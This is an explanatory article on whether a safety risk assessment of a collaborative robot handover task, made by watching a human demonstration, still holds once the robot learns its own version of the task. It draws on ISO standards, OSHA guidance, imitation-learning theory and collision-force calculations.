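# Does a Safety Assessment of a Demonstrated Task Still Hold After a Robot Learns It?

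## What does a safety assessment of a collaborative robot task cover?

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot arm that works in the same space as people instead of behind a fence. Before it starts work, the company that installs it has to carry out a risk assessment, a written study of how the robot could injure someone, how likely and how serious the injury would be, and what will prevent it. Workers can teach some of these robots a job by showing it to them, a method called learning from demonstration. The robot then performs its own version of the job, which may be faster than the demonstration, take a different path or press harder on whatever it touches. The risk assessment may not cover that version.

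Suppose a worker in an assembly shop teaches a robot arm to pass 2 kg metal parts to a colleague across a bench. The worker leads the gripper to a part by hand, closes it and guides the arm to the spot where the colleague will take the part. A safety engineer watches the worker do this a few times. The arm moves slowly, keeps the part low and stays well away from the colleague's hands, so the engineer judges the job safe. Then the worker lets go, and the robot passes the next part across alone. The colleague now works opposite a robot that computes its own movements, but the engineer judged movements that a person was steering.

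### Following the steps at the bench

Machine designers take their vocabulary from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A replacement for the 2010 edition is being drafted, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gives 14 September 2026 as the end of public comment on the draft. An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. A risk assessment consists of risk analysis and risk evaluation. Analysis means setting the limits of the machine, identifying the hazards and estimating the risks, and evaluation means deciding whether those risks need further reduction.

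The draft also defines a task. ISO uses the word for something people do on or near the machine, whereas robot researchers use it for what the robot does. A handover at the bench involves both, and any injury would happen where the colleague's actions and the robot's meet. An assessor therefore needs to know what each of them does, although only the robot's actions change much when it learns.

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* is a convenient guide to the procedure. It is a chapter of the manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors. The chapter follows the 2012 US robot standard, which adopted ISO's 2011 text, so it is one edition behind the current ISO standard. It also uses "risk assessment" more broadly than ISO does, for a sequence of seven steps that include protective measures and validation.

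The assessor begins with the intended use, which covers the job's normal and less usual sequences, the misuse one can reasonably expect, and the space the arm will move in. At the bench, the arm uses one gripper to move one kind of metal part, weighing 2 kg, along one route, while a colleague stands on the far side and sometimes leans in. The assessor then lists everything people do near the arm. The colleague takes parts, somebody clears a jam, a cleaner wipes the bench, and other staff walk past. For each activity, the assessor writes down the hazards. The arm could strike the colleague's forearm, the part could trap fingers against the bench, and a loose grip could drop the part on a foot.

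OSHA's procedure then rates each pairing of activity and hazard on three factors: how severe the injury could be, how often or how long the person is in the danger zone, and whether the person could notice the danger and avoid it. Those ratings give a risk level, which determines how reliable any protective control function has to be. The chance of avoiding the danger depends a good deal on how the robot moves, because people can dodge a slow arm on a familiar path.

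The assessor then picks measures, preferring to remove a hazard by design, then to add guards and sensors, and only then to rely on signs, training and gloves. According to the chapter, warnings and instructions cannot be the main protection against a risk that is medium or higher before any measures are applied. The team then checks that the measures match the risks and validates the result. If the robot may touch people, validation includes measuring the force and pressure of the contact. Nobody should start a hazardous task before the team has validated the assessment and trained the workers on it.

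The assessment that the chapter describes takes time. It involves a team with a leader, meetings that every member can attend, open discussion and a written document that everyone signs.

### One arm, many assessments

Each job needs its own assessment, even on the same robot, because much of the danger comes from things other than the arm. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of the standard ISO 10218-2 on industrial robot applications, gives the examples of a hot metal bolt, which is a small payload that can injure, and a box of paper tissues, which is a large one that cannot. The same arm could carry either along the same path at the same speed.

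The standard therefore applies its requirements to the *robot application*. The robot is the arm with its controller and the means to teach or program it. Adding a gripper or other tool, and the sensors and equipment the tool needs, makes it a robot system. The robot application consists of the robot system, the workpieces, the task program, and the machinery and equipment that support the intended tasks. ISO lists this shift from robot system to robot application first among the main changes from the 2011 edition. An arm sold as a "cobot" may suit a collaborative application, but the new text does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative.

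The definition treats the means of teaching as part of the robot and the task program as part of the application. In a robot that learns, the task program's role is filled by a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. On a natural reading, then, teaching the arm a new handover replaces part of the validated application.

European law makes the same distinction. The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a machine as an assembly of parts joined together "for a specific application". An assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself counts only as partly completed machinery, and ISO puts a bare industrial robot in this category.

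OSHA's chapter applies the principle even to two installations with identical equipment in the same plant, which should each have their own assessment. They may handle different parts, in which case the robot's path, its pose and perhaps its tool will differ. Even if they do the same work, one may stand beside a wall, where it could trap someone, and the other beside a walkway. Learning can also change a robot's path and pose without any change to the hardware.

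Marvel, Falco and Marstio (2015), in *Characterizing Task-Based Human-Robot Collaboration Safety in Manufacturing*, turned the task-based view into a method for assessing a collaborative system offline, early in design, from a description of the task. They illustrate the method with example tasks. The description includes the tooling, the nature and duration of the expected contacts between robot and person, and the pressures and forces those contacts pass on to the person. A designer can then find a bad contact on paper and remove it before anyone works with the robot. But the designer must be able to list the expected contacts in advance. For the handover, the tooling is known beforehand. How long the part would press on a hand, and from which direction, depends on a motion that does not exist until the robot has learned it.

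Two papers find weaknesses in how ordinary collaborative robot tasks are assessed, even before learning is involved. *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, 2020) reviews the research literature against ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots that ISO has since mostly absorbed into the 2025 standard. Installers have to show that they looked for the hazards in the shared task, and they are supposed to base the safeguards on what they found. The review often could not determine how the hazards identified in published studies had led to the safeguards, which makes it hard to verify that the safeguards suffice. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) judges the procedures in current ISO standards often insufficient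 for the number of design factors and interactions in such workplaces.

### Keeping apart, or touching gently

Most of this detail would not matter for a robot behind a fence. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, point out that the traditional safety argument shows only that the isolation works, which is usually much easier than assessing the robot's technology. That argument would still hold if a fenced robot learned a new path. Without the fence, two measures provide most of the protection it gave.

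Speed and separation monitoring keeps the moving robot and the person apart. A scanner or similar sensor covers the area around the bench. The robot slows down when the colleague comes near, and if the colleague keeps approaching, it stops before the two can touch. OSHA's chapter adds that where safety depends on the robot staying below some speed, a safety function has to monitor that speed. A safety function is a control function whose failure could raise the risk of injury, so engineers build it to a stated reliability, and an ordinary speed setting in a program does not qualify as one.

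Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. The limits differ by body region and aim to prevent pain as well as injury. They also depend on whether the person's hand can move away freely or is pinned against something fixed, such as the bench. The installer must prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat. Some arms are so light and slow that they could hardly exceed the limits. Others depend on sensors, such as torque sensors in every joint, and on safety functions that slow or stop the arm. Both kinds usually run at speeds and loads far below their maximum. Many installations combine force limiting with monitoring of how close people are, so that the arm runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact would be tolerable when somebody approaches.

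The installer has to set values for both measures, and at the bench those values come from the handover. How hard the part hits a hand depends on how fast the arm carries it. Whether the hand can give way depends on whether the path goes down towards the bench or across above it. Eder and colleagues note that the force, duration and location of a contact vary greatly between tasks and between people, and they suggest that a robot might need a calibration phase to fit it to the person it will work with.

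An installer who has to convince someone else, such as a customer or an inspector, can set all this out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the handover, the main claim would be that the arm can pass 2 kg parts across this bench without injuring the people around it. Narrower claims support that one, for instance that the arm cannot pin a hand hard enough to hurt it, and evidence supports each of them, here the readings from a force gauge placed where the hand would be. Eder and colleagues borrow a definition of dependability as "the ability to deliver a service that can *justifiably* be trusted", and they add that a flawless design is of little use if its makers cannot show people that it is flawless before they use it. Writing the argument down also shows what each piece of evidence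 depends on, such as the force readings having come from one motion, at one speed, with one part in the gripper.

### Teaching by showing

*A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) describes a robot that learns a task from a person's actions instead of from explicit programming. This is economically attractive because factories are moving from long runs of one product to small batches of many, and each new batch would otherwise need an expert to rewrite the program. With demonstration, someone who knows the job but nothing about robotics can teach the robot.

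A worker can demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand, as at the bench, by steering it by remote control, or by doing the job with their own hands while sensors record it. If the robot moves during teaching, an engineer who judges the demonstration sees it move slowly, because OSHA's chapter limits every part of the application to 250 mm per second while somebody teaches in manual mode.

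OSHA's glossary describes an older, simpler kind of robot teaching, in which someone moves the arm through a path while the controller stores a series of positions. The robot then replays them. If the part lies ten centimetres to the left of its usual place, the gripper misses it. A robot with a learned policy can work out a new reach, so it produces motions that nobody recorded. This ability is the main reason to buy such a robot, but it also makes the safety assessment difficult.

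Eder and colleagues, following a 2009 survey by Argall, Chernova, Veloso and Browning, distinguish three families of methods by how the robot arrives at its policy. In the first, the robot learns a direct mapping from states to actions. The worker's demonstrations show it how to move for given positions of the gripper and the part, and it moves similarly in similar situations. In the second, the robot learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, together with a reward function that scores the results, and derives the behaviour with the best score. If the score counts only how soon the part arrives, the robot gets no extra credit for copying the worker's low, careful sweep across the bench. In the third, the robot plans, using what it has learned about what must be true before each action and what will be true after it. Grasping, for example, needs an open gripper around the part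 and ends with the part held. The robot chains such actions together to reach the goal, possibly in an order the worker never used.

Barekatain and colleagues also distinguish motion-based tasks from contact-based ones, which matters for safety. In motion-based tasks, such as picking a part up and putting it down, the robot learns a trajectory and follows it closely, yielding little or not at all to outside forces. In contact-based tasks, such as pushing a peg into a tight hole, it learns how to respond to forces and has to yield to them. The handover involves both, because carrying the part across is motion and releasing it into somebody's hand is contact. If the robot learned the whole job as pure motion, nothing in the policy would make the arm yield to a forearm in its path, and only the safety functions would protect the person.

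They also observe that a difficult step may need a second attempt, so the robot must learn what to do when the first one fails. An assessor has to consider these recovery movements too, but may not see any during the assessment. They write that when a task is shared with people, the teacher must also teach the robot safety strategies. This is a lot to ask of a teacher whose main qualification is knowing how to do the task, such as passing a part across a bench.

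### Assessing a task that the robot has not learned yet

Eder and colleagues, who came from computer science, industry and experimental psychology, compared these two practices in 2014.

A robot that helps people at close quarters cannot be fenced off from them, so its safety has to come from the design of the robot, the workplace and the shared task. Under TS 15066, then still a draft, experts were to identify the hazards and assess the risks of the specific task, and use the results to set values such as the robot's maximum speed and minimum distance from the person. To do this, they need the hardware, software, workplace and task specification to be final before the robot goes into service. They also have to assume that they can foresee every hazardous condition and guard against it.

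A robot that people teach on the spot does not meet those requirements, because it goes into service with no task. The operator, whom the assessment should protect, chooses and defines the task and trains the robot to do it. Eder and colleagues conclude that each newly learned task needs its own safety assurance.

An engineer who assesses a task by watching the demonstration may not have assessed what the robot learns, because the robot may reach the same goal by different movements. This happened when a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human example, and it becomes more likely the more the teacher's body differs from the robot's. Even if the demonstration met every safety requirement, the dynamics of the learned task may differ enough, in the paper's words, "for the original safety assessment to no longer hold", and somebody may have to repeat the assessment on what the robot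 learned.

The learning itself also needs assurance. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, so it learns what to avoid partly by doing it, which is intolerable when a person is standing at the bench. Eder and colleagues also see an opportunity, because a person who takes part in the training can steer the robot towards safe actions. They suggest that some of the learning could take place in a virtual workplace. More generally, they propose building safety requirements into the learning algorithms and doing part of the assurance while the robot is running, an idea they take from earlier work on "just-in-time certification".

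This position paper reports no experiments and, by its own account, poses more questions than it answers. Its best-supported claim is that assessment presumes a finished task. In 2014 that claim rested on a draft specification, but the 2025 standard now includes the task program in the definition of what companies must validate. OSHA's rule that no hazardous task starts before validation also supports the claim. Yet a worker can show the robot a new handover in a few minutes and have it running before the assessment team meets.

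The claim that the learned task will differ *enough* to matter is weaker. Eder and colleagues say "may", and their only worked example is a pendulum on a robot's hand, which is very different from a metal part on a bench. A difference in motion also does not have to be a difference in risk. Few engineers would be concerned if the robot carried the part a centimetre higher than the worker did and no faster.

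An engineer could also avoid the problem by assessing a whole range of handovers in advance, covering the speeds, positions, loads, tools and contacts that the bench allows. The paper touches on this only briefly, when it mentions that experts may set their limits as fixed values or as ranges. A learned handover that stayed within this assessed envelope would need no new assessment, even if nobody had seen it before. ISO's 2024 draft partly supports this approach by adding the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to what designers consider when they identify hazards. But the engineer has to set limits on the things that learning can change. If the only limit were on speed, a robot that had learned to carry the part slowly at the height of the colleague's face would still pass.

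## Why does a learned task differ from its demonstration?

An engineer has to know what learning can change in order to set limits that still cover the handover after the robot has learned it. Learning can change the speed, the path, the contact force and the consistency from one run to the next, for different reasons. Roboticists encountered one of these reasons in the 1990s, when a robot failed at a task because it copied its teacher.

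### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum example that Eder and colleagues mention comes from Atkeson and Schaal (1997). In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, they tried to teach a difficult movement to a robot arm, built roughly like a human one, by demonstrating it once. A person held a pendulum that hung straight down and moved their hand until the pendulum swung up and balanced above the hand.

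A companion paper, *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), concluded that simply mimicking the demonstrated motion is not adequate for the pendulum task. A pendulum gains height only if the hand pushes at the right moments, so small discrepancies can spoil the swing.

Instead, the robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and a planner used both to compute a movement. Atkeson and Schaal also found it useful to let the robot learn directly from its attempts, without the model, because this made up for errors in the model and for how slowly the robot learned the model.

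Such a planner searches for a movement that scores well, which may differ from the person's. The distance the hand travels can change, along with its speed and acceleration. At the bench, if the score depends only on how soon the part arrives, the planner could start and stop the arm abruptly, even if the worker moved gently.

This is one difficult task on one arm. Carrying a part slowly across a bench does not depend on timing in the same way, so a direct copy would often work. Learning from repeated attempts applies more readily to other tasks. An engineer who assessed one attempt could be assessing a movement that the robot would change in the next.

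### What the worker's hands did

When a worker guides the arm, their muscles do part of the job. Sensors in the joints record where the arm went, but positions alone do not show how hard the worker pushed. A worker pressing a part into a fixture stops when they feel it seat, but the recording contains only the final position.

When the motors take over, the force the arm applies on contact depends on how stiffly the controller holds it to its commanded position. Barekatain and colleagues describe impedance control, in which the end of the arm behaves like a spring and damper. Suppose the next part is slightly thicker, so that the recorded end position lies 5 mm inside it. At a soft setting of 300 newtons per metre, the arm would press with 1.5 newtons. At a stiff setting of 10,000, it would press with 50, even though the commanded path is the same. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out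 in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that commanding a position into a stiff surface produces large forces, so nobody can judge safety from positions alone. They also warn of short force peaks when contact begins.

A robot can also learn forces. Barekatain and colleagues report methods that learn a force profile along with the motion for rolling dough, wiping boards and grinding. But impedance control needs an arm that can regulate its joint torques, and many industrial robots are stiff and control only position. These robots need an external force sensor and a different control scheme to yield at all.

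Remote control has a similar gap. In *SAIL*, Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that operators often use a soft controller because it feels smooth, but the arm then lags behind the commanded positions. Most policies learn those commanded positions. SAIL, a system for running learned policies faster, instead learns the positions the arm actually reached and follows them with a much stiffer controller. This makes fast motion more accurate, but the reached positions do not show how far past a surface the operator commanded the arm to go in order to press on it. On a board-wiping task, SAIL succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, against 9 of 10 for a simpler sped-up policy. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller could not adjust to sustained contact at higher speed, though with ten runs each, the difference could also be chance.

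A towel-folding test shows more clearly how much the controller matters. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a policy run with an ordinary joint controller folded the towel in 13% of trials. The same policy succeeded in 97% of trials with a controller that plans within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and torque. An engineer who assesses a learned task therefore has to assess the policy and the controller together, because the motion depends on both.

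The worker is also cautious during the demonstration, slowing down or waiting if the colleague leans in. The recording then contains a pause without the reason for it, and later processing may remove the pause. Moon and colleagues measure progress by distance along the path, so a pause takes no time in their retimed demonstrations. That makes sense for stacking cups, where pauses often come from an inexperienced operator's hesitation. At the bench, the worker could have been waiting during the deleted pause for the colleague's fingers to be clear of the part.

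### Playing a movement back faster or farther

Some methods are designed to change the demonstrated motion, and for one popular family the change follows directly from the equations. A movement primitive is a reusable building block of motion, such as a reach or a throw. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey more than 700 papers on them. The best-known kind, which Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013) set out in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, can learn a motion from a single demonstration. In the form that *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) uses, each coordinate of the arm follows one equation:

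τ²ÿ = αβ(g − y) − ατẏ + (g − y₀) f(x)

Here y is the position, ẏ the velocity and ÿ the acceleration. The movement starts at y₀ and ends at the goal g, and the parameter τ sets its duration. The constants α and β make the arm behave like a damped spring that pulls towards the goal. The learned term f alters this spring motion to give the path its demonstrated shape. It depends on a phase x, which falls from 1 towards 0 during the movement according to τẋ = −aₓx, where aₓ is another constant. As x falls, f fades out, so the arm always ends at the goal.

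To run the movement s times faster, the robot divides τ by s. If y(t) is the original motion, then y(st) passes through the same positions in 1/s of the time. By the chain rule, its velocity is s times the original and its acceleration is s² times the original. On the left side of the equation, τ² is divided by s² and the acceleration is multiplied by s², so their product is unchanged. The product of τ and velocity in the damping term is unchanged for the same reason. The phase also runs s times faster, so f acts at the same points of the path. The equation therefore still holds, and the robot follows the same path at s times the speed and s² times the acceleration.

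Kinetic energy is ½mv², so it also grows with s². A 2 kg part moving at 0.25 m per second, the teaching limit, carries about 0.06 joules. It carries 0.25 joules at twice that speed and 0.56 at three times, and the energy of the moving arm grows in the same proportion. If the brakes slow the arm at a fixed rate, the stopping distance also grows with s². The torques needed to accelerate the arm grow with s² too, while those needed to hold it up against gravity stay the same. Hollerbach (1983), in *Dynamic Scaling of Manipulator Trajectories*, used a time-scaling property of this kind to determine whether an arm's motors can follow a planned motion and, if they cannot, how to change the motion's speed.

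The factor (g − y₀) scales the movement when the goal changes. If the colleague holds out a hand twice as far away and the duration stays the same, the whole movement doubles in size, so speed and acceleration double and kinetic energy quadruples.

Stretching can also distort the path, because each coordinate has its own equation and stretches separately. Suppose the colleague's hand was 2 cm above the pick-up point during teaching, and the worker lifted the part 10 cm on the way to clear a tray. If the next hand is 6 cm above the pick-up point, the height difference triples, and so does the lift, to 30 cm. If the next hand is 2 cm below the pick-up point, the scaling factor becomes negative and the lift turns into a 10 cm dip towards the bench. *Learning Feedback Terms for Reactive Planning and Control* (2016) gives the factor as the ratio of the new distance to the demonstrated one, so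 a small demonstrated distance can make the factor very large.

Gutierrez and colleagues call new targets a weak point of dynamic movement primitives and describe later versions that avoid large accelerations. One version removes the distance factor from the learned term, so that a 10 cm lift stays 10 cm. But *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2019) points out that the motion then no longer always adapts properly to a larger or smaller scale. An engineer therefore needs to know which version the robot uses, because the same new target can produce different paths.

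### Faster than the teacher on purpose

Most recent robots learn with neural networks that take camera images as input and have no explicit τ. These robots usually move at the slow pace of the operators who demonstrated the task. Since 2025, many groups have worked on making them move faster than their demonstrations, because a robot's value to a factory depends on how many parts it handles.

Arachchige and colleagues reached up to 4 times the demonstrated speed in simulation and about 3.2 times on real robots. They tested the real robots on seven tasks, with ten runs each. The last column of the table squares the speed ratio, which gives the factor by which kinetic energy would increase if speed rose by the same factor along the whole path.

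| Task in the SAIL tests | Speed relative to demonstration | Successful runs | Kinetic energy, if speed rose evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1.76× | 4 of 10 | 3.1× |
| Folding cloth | 2.22× | 3 of 10 | 4.9× |
| Packing chicken | 2.30× | 9 of 10 | 5.3× |
| Serving with two arms | 2.39× | 7 of 10 | 5.7× |
| Baking | 2.54× | 10 of 10 | 6.5× |
| Plating fruit | 2.67× | 8 of 10 | 7.1× |
| Wiping a board | 3.26× | 7 of 10 | 10.6× |

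SAIL slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the motion is geometrically complicated, and runs fast otherwise. The researchers set it to a fivefold speed-up, and wherever the arm actually moved five times as fast, its kinetic energy would be 25 times as high. It slows down to protect the grasp. In a handover, such a robot would probably slow down for the release, which helps protect the colleague's hand, but nothing would make it slow down halfway across the bench, where a forearm might be.

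Moon and colleagues sped up robot demonstrations to match the pace of people moving a handheld gripper, which is quicker than steering a robot remotely. They trained a model on recordings of people using the gripper, then used it to predict how fast a person would follow each part of a robot's path. After retraining on the retimed demonstrations, a robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A robot can therefore run faster than its demonstration and still be reliable, at least on tasks like this one.

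They also found that choosing faster demonstrations did little by itself to speed up the policy. The fastest recordings in a large collection had 1.5 times the average pace, but a policy trained only on them was just 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the whole collection. So an engineer cannot reliably infer a policy's speed from the speed of its demonstrations, even when nobody has deliberately accelerated the policy.

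Some methods change the robot's speed while it runs. *AdaTempo* (2026) distinguishes these from methods that alter the demonstrations or the training, including its own. *SpeedTuning* (2026) leaves the learned task policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that chooses the speed, balancing speed against success. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a system called TempoVLA that chooses a speed based on the current camera view. Its own method compares the actions proposed at each available speed against motion constraints and the task context. With such methods, the same policy may perform one part of the task slowly and the next quickly, so a single speed measurement on the finished robot is not enough to establish its speed throughout the task.

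### Small errors that grow

A robot would drift from the demonstration even if the goal were to repeat it exactly. The simplest learning methods, called behaviour cloning, predict the teacher's action directly from the situation. Standard theory for this kind of prediction assumes that test cases resemble the training cases and do not depend on earlier predictions. A robot violates that assumption because each action helps determine the next situation.

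Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many mistakes this can lead to. Suppose a task takes T steps and, in situations the teacher also encountered, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes per run would be εT. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.1, or an average of one mistake in ten runs.

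But a mistake may take the arm to a place where the worker never took it. The policy has no examples from there, so in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε, so the expected number over the run is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

In the example this is about 5. Researchers usually quote the simpler, looser bound εT², which gives 10. Either way, the expected number of mistakes could be many times the 0.1 expected from the error rate alone, and a task twice as long has four times the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that for some problems the expected number of mistakes does grow with the square of the task's length. The recordings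 in Moon and colleagues' experiments ran at 15 steps per second, so a 100-step task would last less than seven seconds.

The bound assumes that the policy never recovers, but many policies do. A gripper that drifts 1 cm to the left still has the part in view and may correct itself. Even so, the bound shows that a low error rate on the recorded demonstrations does not guarantee that the robot will stay near the demonstrated path. In a handover, the accumulated deviation may be largest at the end, where the colleague's hand is.

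Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this by letting the robot make its mistakes during training. In their method, DAgger, the learned policy runs, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The robot adds these corrections to its examples, retrains and repeats the process. The bound then becomes uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u equal to 1 and the same error rate, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, where a wrong action hurts nobody. At a bench, a half-trained policy would have to move the arm to collect the corrections, and each round of training would produce a new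 policy.

The analysis so far counts mistakes as if the robot chose from a fixed list of actions. A real arm chooses joint angles or positions on a continuous scale, so it never matches the teacher exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation grew by 5% at each step, for example, 1 mm would become about 13 cm after 100 steps.

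The result is surprising because the teacher acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out. The exponential growth still occurs in some of these systems if the learned policy is also smooth and deterministic, regardless of the learning algorithm. The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone, where a correction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. In a simulation of a system built to have this difficulty, the learned policies eventually did worse than sending no commands at all.

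Current robots use methods that can prevent this exponential growth of errors. Policies can predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before taking in new information. They can also choose actions partly at random. Diffusion policies do this by building up each action step by step from random noise. Teachers can help by varying their demonstrations enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system is stable without the policy. For systems without this stability, they proved that adding random noise to the teacher's actions during some demonstrations helps, because the recordings then also show how to correct small deviations.

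An arm that follows commanded positions with a good low-level controller counts as stable in their sense, so a competent developer can avoid exponential drift with most industrial arms. The guarantee does not extend to everything the arm might handle. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a system is unstable by itself, ordinary demonstrations alone cannot rule out exponential drift, whatever the algorithm. Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum is unstable in this way when upright.

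Chunking also affects anyone near the robot, because the policy does not react to anything new during a chunk. Simchowitz and colleagues used chunks of four and eight actions in their simulations. At 15 actions per second, eight actions take about half a second. If the colleague reaches in just after a chunk has started, the safety functions can still stop the arm, but the policy will not steer around the hand until the chunk ends.

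### New situations, and more than one right way

The robot may also face situations that were not demonstrated. The next part may lie in a new place or have a different shape, or a different colleague may be standing at the bench. There is then no demonstrated motion to compare with, and the policy generalizes from its examples in whatever way its training produced.

In a shared task, a new colleague matters more than a new part, because the person's behaviour is part of the situation. Barekatain and colleagues note that collaborative tasks have a more complicated logic, since the robot's actions can depend on its partner's, and that the robot may have to predict the partner's intention. A new colleague who reaches early, or with the other hand, may therefore cause the robot to make a movement that never occurred during teaching.

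Demonstrations often contain several valid ways of doing a task. One worker may carry the part to the left of a tray on the bench and another to the right. A policy that averages these examples would carry the part into the tray. Engineers often choose diffusion policies partly to avoid this, because such policies can represent both routes and pick one on each run. An engineer could therefore watch ten runs go left and then see the eleventh go right.

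The choice can change during a run, since the policy replans every fraction of a second. Arachchige and colleagues found that successive plans sometimes diverged, making the arm jerk from one to the other, and that this got worse at higher speeds. Their method, SAIL, steers each new plan towards the end of the previous one, unless the arm is lagging so far behind that the previous plan has become misleading.

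The cup-stacking experiment suggests that variety in the demonstrations matters for present-day policies too. The robot used π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. When Moon and colleagues trained it on all the demonstrations, retimed to the pace of the shortest quarter, it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. When they trained it on that quarter alone, it succeeded in only 9 of 30, although the pace was about the same. This is likely because fewer examples cover fewer cup positions and fewer corrections, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. It also tested only a single trained task, without new objects or new people, so the 29 successes are not evidence of how the robot would behave with a person it had never worked with.

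### Differences that somebody chose

Some differences between a learned task and its demonstration are deliberate. A company may double the speed of a learned handover, let the robot reach for hands anywhere within a marked area, or install a stiffer controller. Before the robot runs, an engineer can specify these changes in numbers and work out some of their consequences, such as the fourfold increase in kinetic energy when the speed doubles.

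A learned task can differ from its demonstration in ways that nobody chose. The arm may drift 3 cm by the end of the movement, switch from one route to another halfway across, or press on a fixture because there is no human hand to feel when the part is seated. These differences do not appear in any setting, and an engineer can find them only by examining or running the learned policy with its controller.

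In the pendulum task, Atkeson and Schaal chose to have the robot plan its own movement from a learned reward function, but they did not specify the resulting movement. With *SpeedTuning*, developers specify what to reward, and training determines how fast the arm moves at each point. A developer can therefore be responsible for the objective but unable to predict the motion.

Deliberate changes to a task can also have unintended effects. Arachchige and colleagues sped up a robot, and in one simulated task the extra momentum sometimes made it throw a can out of the workspace. Their system corrects for errors in how the arm follows its commands, but it has no model of how objects behave at higher speed. If an engineer approves a doubled speed from the equations alone, the calculation covers the arm and a part that stays in the gripper, but not a part that slips out.

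## How much change is enough to break the assessment?

A learned handover can be safe even if it runs faster than the demonstration, and dangerous even if it runs slower, for instance because it passes too close to a fixture. To judge whether it is safe, an engineer has to go back to the quantities behind the original assessment. These are the force and pressure of contact if the robot may touch people, or the distance at which it must begin stopping if it has to keep clear of them. ISO has formulas for the force and the distance, and an engineer can use them to calculate both for the bench.

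### How hard the arm hits

ISO's limits for contact between robots and people come from TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 adopts the methods and limits unchanged, so the contact values below apply under both documents. ISO labels Annex M informative, which means it is guidance. The standard's requirements do include Annex L, a normative annex on separation distances.

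Zanella and colleagues derive the force of a collision from a simple model. The arm is a single mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part it strikes is a mass m_H at rest. Between them sits a spring of stiffness k, which stands for the soft tissue. On contact the spring compresses, slowing the arm and pushing the body part along, until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). At this moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. The energy in the spring is the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

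½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) × (m_R v / (m_R + m_H))² = ½ μ v², with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ combines the two masses and is always smaller than the lighter one. A spring that pushes with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v √(μk)

So the peak force grows in proportion to the speed, although the kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed. TS 15066 reaches the same result by assuming the collision is completely inelastic, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

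TS 15066 calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of the load. Suppose the moving parts at the bench weigh 18 kg, the gripper 1 kg and the metal part 2 kg. The effective mass is then 9 + 3 = 12 kg. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness k of 25 newtons per millimetre and a body mass of 40 kg. So μ is 12 × 40 / 52, or about 9.2 kg, and the square root of μk is about 480 newtons for each metre per second of speed.

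At 0.4 m per second, the arm would hit the colleague's chest with a force of about 192 newtons. The limit for a brief contact with the chest is 280 newtons, which the arm would reach at about 0.58 m per second. If the engineer approved the handover at 0.4 m per second, the learned version could run 40% faster and narrowly pass, but at twice the approved speed it would hit with about 384 newtons and fail.

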